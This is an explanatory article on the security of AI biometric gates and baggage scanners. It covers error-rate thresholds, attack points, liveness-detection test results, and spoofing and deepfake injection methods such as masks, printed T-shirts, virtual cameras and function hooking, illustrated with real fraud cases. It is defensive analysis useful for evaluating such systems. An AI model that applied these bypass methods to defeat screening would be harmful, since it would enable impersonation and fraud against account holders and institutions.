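# Defence in depth for AI-based access and screening systems: spoofing, adversarial inputs, intrusion and independent testing

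## What does it mean for an AI system to be a security boundary?

An AI-based access or screening system uses a trained model to help decide who or what may pass a controlled point. Examples include face recognition gates, fingerprint locks, X-ray scanners that flag weapons in luggage, and cameras that search crowds for people on a watch list. The model is trained on examples, usually many labelled images, and outputs a number, such as a score for how alike two faces are or how strongly part of an X-ray image resembles a knife. Someone has to choose the threshold at which the door opens or the alarm sounds.

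A security boundary is a point where a system must stop anything that is not authorised to cross, such as a gate, login or checkpoint. Traditionally, locks, guards and passwords have done this. Whether an AI model can do it depends on how the model fails, especially when someone is trying to make it fail.

### From enrolment to the opened door

Before an employee can use a face gate at an office entrance, she must enrol. A member of staff checks her identity document, a camera takes her picture, and software reduces the picture to a template, a compact list of numbers that describes her face. The system stores the template under her name as her reference and compares every later capture with it. *Biometric System Security* (Adler, 2007) identifies a weakness in enrolment, because the claim of identity rests on documents, and even passports often rest on weaker "breeder documents" such as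 birth certificates. A gate can therefore recognise a face without error for years and still be admitting someone under a false name.

To enter, the employee touches her badge to a reader, and the badge number selects her reference. A camera captures her face. Software finds and crops the face in the picture, and a quality check discards the capture if it is too dark or blurred. Presentation attack detection (PAD), also called liveness detection, estimates whether the camera is facing a live person or a spoof, such as a photo, a replayed video or a mask. A feature extractor turns the capture into a template of the same kind as the reference. The matcher, the model at the centre of the system, compares the template with the reference and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the software treats them as belonging to the same person and signals the lock to release.

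Errors can arise at any of these steps, and the matcher does not always cause the most. In the US Department of Homeland Security's 2022 trial of face recognition systems, the camera was the major source of error, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*.

A baggage scanner passes X-rays through a bag and builds an image in which dense materials stand out. An object detector, a model trained on images of bags with and without prohibited items, draws boxes around possible prohibited items and gives each box a label and a confidence score. Boxes that score above the threshold appear on an officer's screen, and the officer clears the bag or opens it. The scanner has no enrolment step, so the detector has no stored reference for the particular knife in a bag. If it detects the knife, it does so because similar knives appeared in the training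 images.

The office gate performs one-to-one verification. Someone claims to be a certain person, and the matcher compares her only with that person's reference. A watch-list camera performs one-to-many identification, comparing each passing face with every reference in a database. Object detection recognises categories of things, not individual people.

One-to-many matching produces more false matches than one-to-one matching at the same threshold, because it compares each person with many references. Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 comparisons between different people, and a watch list holds 1,000 references. If the comparisons err independently, the chance that an innocent passer-by matches somebody on the list is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 9.5%. An error rate that may be acceptable for one-to-one checks at an office door would stop nearly one traveller in ten at a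 station, so a watch-list system needs a much stricter threshold.

### Two error rates and one threshold

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with their own reference that the matcher wrongly rejects. With *s* for the similarity score and *t* for the threshold:

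FMR(*t*) = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given different people)

FNMR(*t*) = P(*s* < *t*, given the same person)

Raising *t* lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. In one idealised matcher, the scores for different-person and same-person comparisons follow bell curves of equal width, with centres six standard deviations apart. A threshold that gives an FMR of 1 in 1,000 then gives an FNMR of about 0.2%. Tightening the FMR to 1 in 10,000 raises the FNMR to 1.1%, and tightening it to 1 in a million raises the FNMR to more than 10%. Real score distributions are messier, but they also overlap, and as long as they do, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

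In the IBM report *Biometrics 101*, Bolle, Connell and colleagues (2002) call the chosen setting the operating point and describe it as a compromise between security and convenience. Standards bodies have shifted this compromise towards security as matchers have improved. Biometric Update reported in *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* that draft guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lowered the required false match rate (FMR) from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

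A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 usually describes people paired at random, and most random pairs are easy to tell apart. An impostor looking for an identity card to steal would rather take one from a person of the same sex and similar age and complexion. The Department of Homeland Security measured the effect of such similarity in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, whose first track tested how well systems match a selfie to the photo on an identity document. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes a test with 16 vendors, 1,632 volunteers and three models of phone. On the median system, demographically similar pairs produced false matches about 11 times as often as randomly selected pairs.

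At that ratio, a matcher with an FMR of 1 in 10,000 would have a rate of 11 in 10,000 for similar impostors, or about 1 in 900. This is only an illustration, since 11 is the ratio for the median system and results varied widely. Ten of the 16 systems met the rally's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, while three rejected the rightful person more than half the time. Seven had acceptable false match rates against similar impostors. The vendor Shufti reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000. Paravision, another vendor, reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million impostor comparisons overall, and it was the only one to stay below 1 in 10,000 against similar impostors.

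The ratio looks fairly stable. In the department's earlier test of the same task, with 1,633 volunteers, impostors who shared the target's demographics succeeded 10 times as often, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

### An attacker who chooses the input

The headline about the 2025 results used the term "spoof attacks", which overstates what took place. Pairing every volunteer's selfie on each of the three phones with every other volunteer's document gives 1,632 × 1,631 × 3 comparisons, which almost exactly matches the figure of nearly 8 million. If the testers calculated the number this way, the impostors were other volunteers who weren't trying to look like anyone else.

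Specialists call this a zero-effort impostor. Adler writes that the false accept rate, which is similar to the FMR but counts whole transactions, measures how well a system resists zero-effort attackers. In 2017, the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in technology, replaced "Active Impostor Attempt" with "Zero-Effort Impostor Attempt" in its certification rules, according to the revision history of its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

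A false match rate (FMR) is an average over some population of inputs, and an attacker has no reason to draw from that population. He looks for the input that scores highest against the target's reference, among those he can present. Even when the average is very low, some inputs may succeed nearly every time, and a good photograph of the target is an obvious candidate. The matcher compares appearance, so a sharp enough photo should score about as well as the target herself, and without presentation attack detection (PAD) the attacker would then get in about as often as she does. Lowering the FMR from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would do little to stop him. PAD is meant to stop such attacks, but its effectiveness varies widely between products, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported for a later phase of the same rally.

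A single guess at a random four-digit PIN also succeeds 1 time in 10,000. As long as the PIN stays secret, an attacker cannot improve those odds by choosing the guess carefully, so the figure holds for every attacker. A face, by contrast, is visible to other people. Adler observes that anyone can record faces, fingerprints and voices without their owner's consent or knowledge, and that the owner cannot replace them afterwards.

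Even an attacker with no mask or photograph can succeed more often than average. Adler describes a classification by Doddington and colleagues in which some users, the "lambs", are easy to imitate, and others, the "wolves", are unusually likely to pass as somebody else. An attacker who could identify these users might recruit wolves or target lambs. The 1 in 900 figure is therefore a better estimate than 1 in 10,000 for an opportunist with a stolen card, but it is not an upper bound for a prepared attacker.

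### Boundary, feature, or extra layer?

Software engineers have had to decide what counts as a security boundary because they need to know which flaws they must fix. Microsoft's *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* sorts protections into categories for this purpose. The company circulated a draft in June 2018, and Nate Warfield of its Security Response Center later announced the first full version, saying that the document would change over time.

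A security boundary, in Microsoft's usage, is a logical separation between code and data that have different levels of trust. Microsoft lists ten and states the goal of each in absolute terms, for example that a program without administrator rights cannot tamper with the kernel, the core of the operating system, or that one user cannot read another's data without authorisation. A security feature builds on the boundaries to give robust protection against a specific threat, and Microsoft expects it to have no design limitation that would prevent it from reaching its goal. A defence-in-depth feature adds protection but may have such limitations. By default, Microsoft issues no security update when someone bypasses a defence-in-depth feature, reasoning that the attacker must still get past something else.

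Windows Hello, which lets people sign in with a face or fingerprint, is in the second category. It is not on the document's list of boundaries, and only listed components count as boundaries. The stated goal of Windows Hello is that an attacker cannot "spoof, phish, or breach" the credential to impersonate a user. Microsoft says it will address reported flaws that defeat this goal if they are severe enough.

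A face matcher does not seem to satisfy the first definition, but its error rate alone doesn't show this, because a boundary can have some chance of failing. Kernels have bugs, and an attacker has a 1 in 2^128 chance of guessing a random 128-bit cryptographic key on each try, yet people still treat both as boundaries.

There are two better reasons to distinguish a biometric matcher from a conventional security boundary. The first is that a matcher can let the wrong person in even when it is working as designed. If a program without the right privileges gets into an operating system's kernel, the system has violated its specification, and engineers can find and fix the fault. But an operator who sets a matcher's threshold to give a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 has accepted that it will sometimes match a stranger. The second reason is that attackers can choose their inputs. The probability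 of guessing a random key stays tiny however an attacker picks the guesses, whereas a matcher's measured FMR applies only to people who aren't trying to fool it.

By the same reasoning, a matcher on its own does not fit well among the security features, because a non-zero false match rate is a design limitation. Microsoft can list Windows Hello as a security feature because its commitment covers the whole sign-in system, of which the matcher is one part. The category reflects what Microsoft has promised to repair, not how hard the system is to fool.

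A face gate that is a door's only protection is in a worse position than any of the three categories allows for. It has the built-in limitations of a defence-in-depth feature. Microsoft justifies leaving such features unrepaired on the grounds that the attacker still has something else to get past, but whoever fools this gate is already inside. The security boundary therefore has to include both the gate and the controls around it, such as the badge, a guard and the locked rooms further in. This is defence in depth in the general sense, where several controls are arranged so that an attacker who defeats one still meets another. How much the extra controls add depends on whether one trick defeats them all.

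### Where an attack can enter

Deciding where to put those other controls requires a map of the places an attacker can reach. The classic map came from IBM, where Ratha, Connell and Bolle set out to describe the security holes in biometric systems in *Secure User Authentication Using Automated Biometrics* (2001). Later writers credit them with a scheme of eight attack points. The thesis *Enhanced Secure Algorithm for Fingerprint Recognition* (2014) lists these in order along the pipeline, from the sensor to the application that requested the check. The points fall into four routes: the sensor, the data feed, the model and the surrounding computers.

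| Attack point | What the attacker reaches | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sensor | Sensor |
| 2 | The channel from sensor to feature extractor | Data feed |
| 3 | The feature extractor | Model, if a crafted input misleads it; surrounding computers, if malware replaces it |
| 4 | The channel from feature extractor to matcher | Surrounding computers |
| 5 | The matcher | Model or surrounding computers, as for the feature extractor |
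| 6 | The database of references | Surrounding computers |
| 7 | The channel from database to matcher | Surrounding computers |
| 8 | The channel from matcher to application, such as a door controller | Surrounding computers |

Publications number the points differently. Bolle and colleagues' own 2002 report counts eleven, adding the enrolment station, its link to the rest of the system and the protected application. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), has a similar diagram but covers only the first arrow, where someone presents a face, a finger or an object to a working sensor. It excludes tampering with the sensor and intercepting its data. A draft companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), covers the second arrow, the injection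 attack, in which the attacker replaces the camera's signal with prepared or synthetic data without presenting anything to the real sensor.

Each route needs a different kind of defence. *Direct attacks using fake images in iris verification* (2008) points out that digital signatures and watermarks cannot help against an attack at the sensor, because it happens in the physical world, before there is any digital data. It also notes that the attacker at the sensor needs no specific knowledge of the system. At the other seven points, according to *Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems* (2022), an intruder needs some knowledge of the system's inner workings and, in most cases, physical access to its components. That description is fairly accurate for a gate in a staffed lobby, but much less so when a bank asks a customer to take a selfie at home, because the camera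 and the device that processes its picture then belong to the applicant.

The classic IBM scheme hardly covers attacks through the model itself. In that scheme, an attack on the feature extractor or the matcher means a Trojan horse, malicious software that substitutes its own output. An adversarial input, which is optimised to make a model err, leaves the software untouched and exploits what the model has learned. It usually enters through the sensor, for example as a printed pattern. Adler came close to the idea in 2007 when he wrote that someone who knew the feature extraction algorithm could design special features into a sample to make the system calculate the wrong features.

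The surrounding computers also matter because, as Serratosa (2020) points out in *Security in biometric systems*, an attacker who can alter the final output makes every earlier protection useless. Adler notes that some biometric door locks house the whole system, including the relay that works the bolt, in the sensor module. An attacker may be able to defeat such a lock simply by physically bypassing the module, however accurate the matcher is.

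The map of attack points comes from biometrics, but a baggage scanner has most of the same ones: the X-ray sensor, the feed to the detector, the detector, and the workstation where the officer reads the result. Only the database of people's biometric references has no counterpart.

### Impersonating, hiding, carrying something through

ISO/IEC's standard on presentation attacks distinguishes biometric impostors, who try to be recognised as someone else, from biometric concealers, who try to avoid matching anyone on record. Serratosa's example of an impostor is a thief who cut off a car owner's finger to get past the fingerprint lock. The finger started the car once, but after that the car's protection against dead samples rejected it. For concealment, he cites four people whom police arrested in June 2009 as they tried to enter Japan with surgically altered fingerprints.

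Adler explains that concealment is easier than impersonation because the features can change in any direction, as long as they change enough to confuse the software, whereas an impostor has to closely resemble one particular face. Smuggling a forbidden object past a scanner is like concealment in this respect. It doesn't matter to the smuggler what label the detector gives a knife, provided the score for "knife" stays below the threshold.

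These aims require moving the threshold in opposite directions. At the office gate, a failed match keeps the door shut, so a higher threshold makes it harder for an impostor to get in. At a watch-list camera or baggage scanner, a failed match lets the person or bag through, so a higher threshold helps the attacker. An airport that compares a traveller's face with both a passport photo and a list of wanted people therefore has to set a separate threshold for each comparison.

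Some attackers want only to make the system unusable. Flooding it with noisy samples can push staff to rely on a guard instead, who may be easier to deceive. Adler warns that in systems that adjust their own thresholds, enrolling many noisy samples can also make matching less strict for everyone. Other attackers do not deceive the machine at all. An employee who has been bribed or threatened presents the live face of an authorised person, so neither PAD nor the matcher has any error to detect.

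## How well are masks, photos and other physical spoofs detected?

Photos, replayed videos and masks shown to a sensor are called presentation attacks, and presentation attack detection (PAD) is used to stop them. In most products, PAD is a trained model with its own score and threshold, so, like the matcher, it makes two kinds of error, and adjusting the threshold to reduce one increases the other.

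### What the detector looks for

A copy of a face differs from a live one in ways that a camera may record. Print loses fine skin texture. A camera pointed at a screen often records moiré, the ripples that appear when two fine grids overlap. Paper, glass and silicone reflect light differently from skin, so highlights fall in the wrong places and colours shift. A photograph is flat and does not move as a head does. It also lacks the very slight colour change that each heartbeat causes in living skin, which software can detect in ordinary video.

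*Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers moved from hand-designed measures of texture and image quality to neural networks that learn cues from labelled examples. Some newer detectors are trained only on genuine faces and treat anything that differs from them as an attack, so in principle developers do not need to foresee the attack.

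Extra sensors add information that a colour picture lacks. A depth camera measures shape, and a near-infrared camera records reflected light at wavelengths where skin and ink may look quite different. Manasa and colleagues consider systems with these sensors more robust, but their cost and complexity keep them out of most deployments. For example, a bank that checks selfies has to rely on the camera in the customer's phone.

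*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) defines passive presentation attack detection (PAD) as a check on images or video that a camera has already captured. Active PAD requires the user to interact with the device in real time, for example by blinking or turning the head. This lets a system request an action the attacker has not prepared for, such as a head turn, which a printed photo cannot perform.

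### Counting the errors

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given kind that PAD classifies as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that PAD classifies as attacks. Both rates measure PAD without the matcher. The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor attacks that the whole system accepts, with PAD and the matcher working together.

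Suppose testers send 1,000 genuine visitors to a face gate and PAD rejects 30 of them, so the BPCER is 3%. The testers then try 400 printed photos and 100 masks. PAD misses 4 photos and 20 masks, so the APCER is 1% for photos and 20% for masks. The matcher accepts all 4 missed photos but only 10 of the 20 missed masks, because the masks are poorer likenesses. The IAPAR is therefore 1% for photos and 10% for masks.

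Pooling the attacks gives 24 misses in 500, or 4.8%, but this is not any particular attacker's chance of getting past PAD. Someone who knows the gate will bring a mask, which is missed more often than a photo. The pooled figure also depends on the mix of attacks tested. With 900 photos instead of 400 and the same error rates, it would fall to 2.9%. Testers therefore report APCER separately for each kind of attack, and the worst figure is usually the one that matters for security.

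### Why a better matcher can be easier to fool

In principle, a face recognition system should score a sharp photo about as high as the person in it. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that tested this with printed and replayed faces. With a few exceptions, the studies found that systems accepted more than 90% of the attacks (the impostor attack presentation accept rate, or IAPAR). The notable exception was an algorithm based on inter-session variability, which accepted fewer copies but, at the same threshold, also rejected many genuine users.

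Ibsen and colleagues take this to suggest that systems that recognise genuine faces better are also more prone to attack. This is probably because developers train a matcher to ignore differences between pictures of the same person, such as lighting, camera and sharpness. A photo of a photo is another picture of the same person with slightly worse colours, so a matcher trained to ignore such differences will also ignore the ones that would reveal the copy.

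Results for masks vary widely. In older experiments with three-dimensional masks, most algorithms accepted more than 78% of them, though the inter-session algorithm accepted 65.7% in one study. When another group tested custom silicone masks of eight people on two commercial systems, the highest mask acceptance rate (IAPAR) was 28.2%, at a threshold that let through 0.1% of ordinary impostors. At a threshold ten times stricter, the systems stopped the masks. A stricter threshold can evidently stop a mask that is only a fair likeness, but it has much less effect on a photo, which shows the target's actual face.

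These studies date from the 2010s and used different methods to set thresholds, so the 90% figure is not the rate for any particular gate on sale today. But if a matcher accepts nearly every good photo, the IAPAR for photos will be almost as high as the APCER, and the system will depend almost entirely on PAD to reject them.

### Attacks that the detector has not met before

Most detectors learn from examples of attacks, but an attacker can use a method that wasn't among them. Ibsen and colleagues studied one such method, wearing a T-shirt with a face printed on it, which border authorities have identified as a possible means of attack. They used 100 shirts, each with a different computer-generated face. At least two of the eight participants wore each shirt, and each wearer took eight poses, which produced 1,608 attack presentations. For the genuine presentations, 19 people took the same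 eight poses, which produced 152.

The attack works only if the software picks out the printed face instead of the wearer's. Three open-source face detectors found the printed face in more than 99% of cases. They nearly always found the wearer's face too unless the wearer covered it, so a simple rule rejecting images with two faces would stop a careless attacker.

The research group had first tested the shirts in 2023. In that test, which assumed that the attacker knew the reference image, two face recognition systems accepted about 99% of the attacks. The group also tried five PAD methods that examine the face region. The best combined several methods and had a detection equal error rate (the rate at which APCER and BPCER are equal) of about 12.5%. Ibsen and colleagues regard this as typical of current face PAD when the type of attack is unknown.

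Part of the trouble is that PAD usually receives only the cropped face, so it can't detect that the face is in the wrong place on the body. The 2026 paper used the whole image and measured the vertical gap between the top of the detected person and the top of the detected face. This gap is larger for a printed face at chest height than for a real one at the top of the body. The check separated all the attacks from all the genuine presentations.

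The perfect score is of limited value because the researchers designed the check for the same attack they tested it on, with one person at a time in front of a plain white wall. They also suggest combining it with conventional PAD, in case an attacker presents the printed face in front of his own. The 12.5% is the better guide to how a gate will cope with an unfamiliar object. The later result does show how easily developers can close such a gap once somebody has found it.

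Manasa and colleagues ran a larger test of the same kind with stretchable nylon masks that carry a printed face. They recorded 28 masks on 25 people and three mannequins, both over the face and on the back of the head, which gave 51,218 attack images. Another 3,760 genuine images came from 100 people. They took all the pictures with an iPhone 11 Pro in an ordinary office. They then ran five published detectors on the images without retraining them. Each detector had four versions, trained on different combinations of older public datasets, none of which contained nylon masks.

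| Detector | Mask on a person's face | On the back of a person's head | On a mannequin's face | On the back of a mannequin's head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF | 1.95% | 6.28% | 6.66% | 6.23% |
| DGUA | 3.39% | 4.43% | 4.15% | 3.39% |
| FLIP | 9.07% | 5.89% | 15.67% | 14.87% |
| LMFD | 12.57% | 9.19% | 12.51% | 11.12% |
| GACD | 17.41% | 28.40% | 20.00% | 20.18% |

The table gives each detector's equal error rate, averaged over its four versions. Two of the five detected a mask they had not been trained on fairly well. GACD's average of 28.4% has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so the same algorithm could be tolerable or nearly useless depending on its training datasets. CF's average on mannequin faces was only 6.7%, but at an APCER of 5% it rejected 29% of genuine images on average. The study measured only detection, so it does not show how often a matcher would have accepted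 the wearer as the person on the mask.

Equal error rates also make detectors look better than they would in use, because testers find the threshold using the attack images, while operators must set it before an attack. Wizwand's *Presentation Attack Detection on MSIrPAD*, a leaderboard that compiles published results, lists six recent detectors that were trained on one kind of fake iris and tested on the others. The best had an equal error rate of 14%, but its listed APCER was 37% with a BPCER of 0.2%, which suggests that its threshold was far too lenient for the unfamiliar fakes. The other five missed between 40% and 99% of the attacks. These figures are too pessimistic for commercial products, since no vendor would train on a single kind of fake, but they show that an equal error rate can understate how many attacks a detector would miss in use.

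Fingerprint PAD has a similar history, and public competitions have tested it since 2009, mostly on sensors that the finger touches. Contactless readers, which photograph the finger, now introduce new kinds of attack, uneven lighting and weaker contrast between the ridges, so experience with contact sensors may not carry over.

### Tests of commercial systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the broadest test of face PAD software in 2023. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) report testing 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers, singly and in combination, on archived images withheld from the developers. All the algorithms worked passively on conventional images, without depth sensors, infrared light or user interaction.

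The types of attack were public knowledge, so the developers could have prepared for them. Several developers' algorithms detected printed photos, replays, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks well, but other types produced high error rates with every algorithm tested. These failures are more worrying than those on T-shirts and nylon, because surprise can't explain them.

The Department of Homeland Security then ran a demonstration of remote identity-checking products. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that the test covered six active and 15 passive systems, with a benchmark of 3% for both APCER and BPCER. Two active and two passive systems stopped every one of more than 1,200 attacks. A later Biometric Update summary reports that one system missed 88% of the printouts and screen replays, although the median system missed only 2%. None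 of the active systems met the benchmark for BPCER, the rate at which genuine users are wrongly rejected. Their rates ranged from 3.5% to 58.6%, while nine of the 15 passive systems met the benchmark.

The department's 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally also tested PAD, with six active and 12 passive systems taking part. According to Paravision (2026), a vendor with a passive entry, the test involved 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack. Class A consists of the easiest attacks to mount, for example holding up a printed photo or replaying a video on a screen. Class B attacks take somewhat more work, such as cutting out a photo or wearing a mask, and class C attacks need specialised hardware or more money. The department set a threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. The BPCER threshold was 5%, looser than the 3% of the earlier demonstration.

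The published APCER is the error rate for the worst subtype of attack within the worst class, according to Incode, which entered both an active and a passive system. A system that stops three subtypes completely and misses 13% of a fourth therefore scores 13%.

Biometric Update reported that only one of the 12 passive systems, Paravision's, met the APCER threshold by this measure. Its APCER was 1.7% and its BPCER about 0.5%. Paravision says the next-best passive system's error rate was eight times its own, which would be about 14%. Eight of the 12 met the BPCER threshold, however. Most of the products therefore rarely mistook genuine users for attackers but let at least one kind of attack through too often.

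Three of the six active systems met the APCER threshold, and one of them also met the goal. Only two of the six met the BPCER threshold. Idemia's was the only active system to meet every threshold, with an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%, both of which would have missed the 3% benchmarks of the earlier demonstration. Identy.io's active system was the only one of the 18 systems with an APCER of 0%. Its BPCER of 6% missed the threshold, but the system was the fastest active one, at about 18 seconds, and had the highest satisfaction rate, at 96.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

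If testers try one kind of attack 100 times and measure a success rate of 0%, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. An applicant at home may also be able to try repeatedly. At an APCER of 1.7%, the chance of getting past PAD at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.983^10, or about 16%. Real attempts are not independent, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again, but a persistent attacker can change the mask.

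A system that stops the most expensive class of attack can still miss cheaper ones. The vendor Aware entered one active and one passive system, and Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the passive system stopped every class C attack but still missed the APCER threshold. It must therefore have let through too many of the cheaper attacks. Aware's active system stopped every attack in classes A and B. A buyer who checked only how well a product detects expensive masks could choose one that accepts much simpler spoofs.

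The department gave the systems aliases in its results, so a system's name is known only if its vendor disclosed it. Vendors with poor scores have little reason to do so, so the named products are a better-than-average sample.

### Passive or active?

Paravision's chief product officer argues from the rally results that passive PAD is no longer the weaker option. The company points to its run time of 2.3 seconds, against 23 seconds for Idemia's active system. It also claims to have outperformed the best active system on security, which is true if Idemia's system was the best. Identy.io's system let through fewer attacks than Paravision's but rejected many more genuine users.

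Biometric Update reported that active systems in the earlier federal demonstration wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 and over. A check that asks people to follow instructions on a phone will tend to wrongly reject more of those who find this difficult. This is a serious problem for a bank or a government office, which cannot choose its customers by age.

However, three of the six active systems in the rally met the APCER threshold, compared with one of the 12 passive systems. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence of a difference. If the four successful systems had been distributed at random among the 18, at least three would have been active about 8% of the time.

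The comparison is also uneven, because the organisers gave the passive systems pictures that had already been taken, while the active systems had to complete the whole capture with a live user. In service, passive systems also depend on a capture step. Howard and colleagues, who work at the department and at the laboratory of its contractor SAIC, measured how passive systems perform with poorer pictures. In September 2024 they photographed 634 volunteers on three models of phone and passed the images to nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to reject about 1% of genuine users.

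When staff guided the volunteers in office lighting, seven of the nine systems kept their BPCER below 3% on every phone. Only four did when an app took the pictures automatically, and only one did in near darkness. One system rejected nobody in office light. In low light, it rejected 66% of people on an iPhone 14 but only 4% on a Samsung phone. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical system with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light would rise to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light. The experiment included no attacks, so it did not test whether darkness also helps spoofs succeed. Darkness may help them indirectly, because an operator with many angry customers will be tempted to relax the threshold, which raises the APCER.

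*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) makes a different case against passive checks. It argues that checking pictures after capture is no longer enough, because this does not stop injection attacks, which bypass the camera. Identy.io sells protection for the capture process, so it has an interest in this argument, just as Paravision has in the speed of passive checks. Identy.io's own system asks for no gestures, which makes it passive in the ordinary sense, but the rally counted it as active because the test covered the complete capture with real users.

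So the two vendors disagree more about whether PAD must control the camera than about whether people should have to turn their heads. Identy.io seems to be right on this point, at least where the camera belongs to the applicant. An injected image involves no paper, screen or mask, so many of the traces that PAD looks for may be absent. A passive check could meet the objection if it ran inside an app that secured the capture. Asking for a head turn would not be enough, because a synthetic video can show one too.

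## What happens when fake video replaces the camera's signal?

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's signal with prepared data. Presentation attack detection (PAD) that catches every mask can still miss this, because the data shows no trace of paper, a screen or silicone. If the data comes from a recording of a real face, it may even contain that person's real skin texture and pulse.

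The prepared data is often a deepfake, an image or video in which a trained model has generated or altered a face. In a live face swap, the attacker sits in front of a real camera while software replaces his face with the target's in every frame, so the swapped face blinks and turns when he does. The review *Face Deepfakes* (2025) concludes that deepfakes rarely fool physical biometric systems but can fool online and mobile ones, because deepfakes now reproduce the blinks and small muscle movements that liveness checks test for.

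Attackers can also play a deepfake in front of a real camera. NDTV's *Gemini To Meta* describes the 2026 arrest of four people in Gujarat, India. Police accuse them of playing deepfake videos on a screen during official identity checks to change the phone numbers linked to victims' records in Aadhaar, the national identity system. This was a presentation attack because a real camera recorded the screen, and PAD should in principle have caught it. The same video would have been an injection attack if it had come from a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera.

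### Where the data can be swapped

Chris Allgrove, co-founder of the test laboratory Ingenium Biometrics, says an attacker can substitute data in the camera feed, in the app or device, or on the link between the app and the remote service that makes the decision (Biometric Update, *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes*, 2026). If the feature extractor runs on the server, all three places lie on one arrow of the old IBM map, the channel from sensor to feature extractor. On a phone, that channel passes through a camera driver, an operating system, an app and a network, usually from different suppliers.

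Allgrove sorts the methods into six classes. Four use a fake or modified capture device: software virtual cameras, hardware virtual cameras, external video capture cards, and emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. The other two replace data from a real device. In function hooking, the attacker alters running software so that a request for camera frames returns something else. In a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker changes the data in transit.

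Some of these methods work better than others. Allgrove says emulators "mostly don't work" against injection attack detection (IAD), the controls that check whether data really came from the expected camera and device. He also says vendors disagree about where their responsibility ends, and some regard data as outside their scope once the app has processed it. A buyer who doesn't ask may find that nobody is protecting the link to the server.

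### From a tax office to a video call

The best-known injection case is recorded in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, which reproduces the record, the attackers bought personal details and sharp face photos on a black market. They animated the photos and used a virtual camera on modified phones to feed the video to a Chinese tax system's face check. Once inside, they issued invoices in a fraud scheme.

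According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, two people ran the scheme from 2018 and collected $77 million. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives a similar sum, $76.2 million, as the value of the fake invoices. The newspaper's version is safer because the face value of an invoice is not necessarily money that anyone received. AVID also files the case under adversarial examples, but the matcher received a picture of the right face and matched it, and nobody seems to have optimised an input against the model.

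In 2021, researchers at the security company CyberArk showed that a computer with an infrared camera had a similar weakness. They built a USB device that identified itself as a camera and sent Windows Hello an infrared picture of the computer's owner. Infrared helps against a photo held up to the lens, but the software did not check whether the picture had come through a lens. The attack required physical access to the computer and a suitable picture of the owner. Microsoft issued a fix that July and also offers a stricter mode that accepts only trusted cameras.

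Criminals have since begun to collect faces in bulk. In 2024 the security company Group-IB described GoldPickaxe, malware that poses as a Thai government app and prompts victims to scan their faces and photograph their identity documents. Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC* suggests that the thieves want to make deepfakes and get into victims' bank accounts, but the company had seen no documented case of this. SecurityBrief UK reports that one person scanned their face in a malicious app and lost more than $40,000, though Group-IB only suspects that GoldPickaxe was responsible. A later Bangladeshi government advisory, BGD e-GOV CIRT's *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe*, describes a resurgence with 19 malware samples, one of them configured to target 118 banking apps. The use of stolen face videos to open accounts is still largely an inference, although their theft is well documented.

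Thieves may not need malware for this. Debroy (2026) reports in *MHA's Deepfake Alert Signals New Front In India's Battle Against Cyber Fraud* that an Indian government advisory of June 2026 warns of video calls and online job interviews in which the caller asks the victim to look at the screen, blink, turn their head or speak. Active PAD requires users to make much the same gestures.

The strongest recent evidence of successful fraud comes from a Dutch court case. In 2026 the court sentenced a 34-year-old man to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for opening 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, according to Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*. During the trial, DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) put the number at 46. For some applications he submitted selfies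 that blended his face with the one on the identity document, and for others he altered the photo on the document. He got some of the documents by advertising a flat and asking would-be tenants for a copy of their ID.

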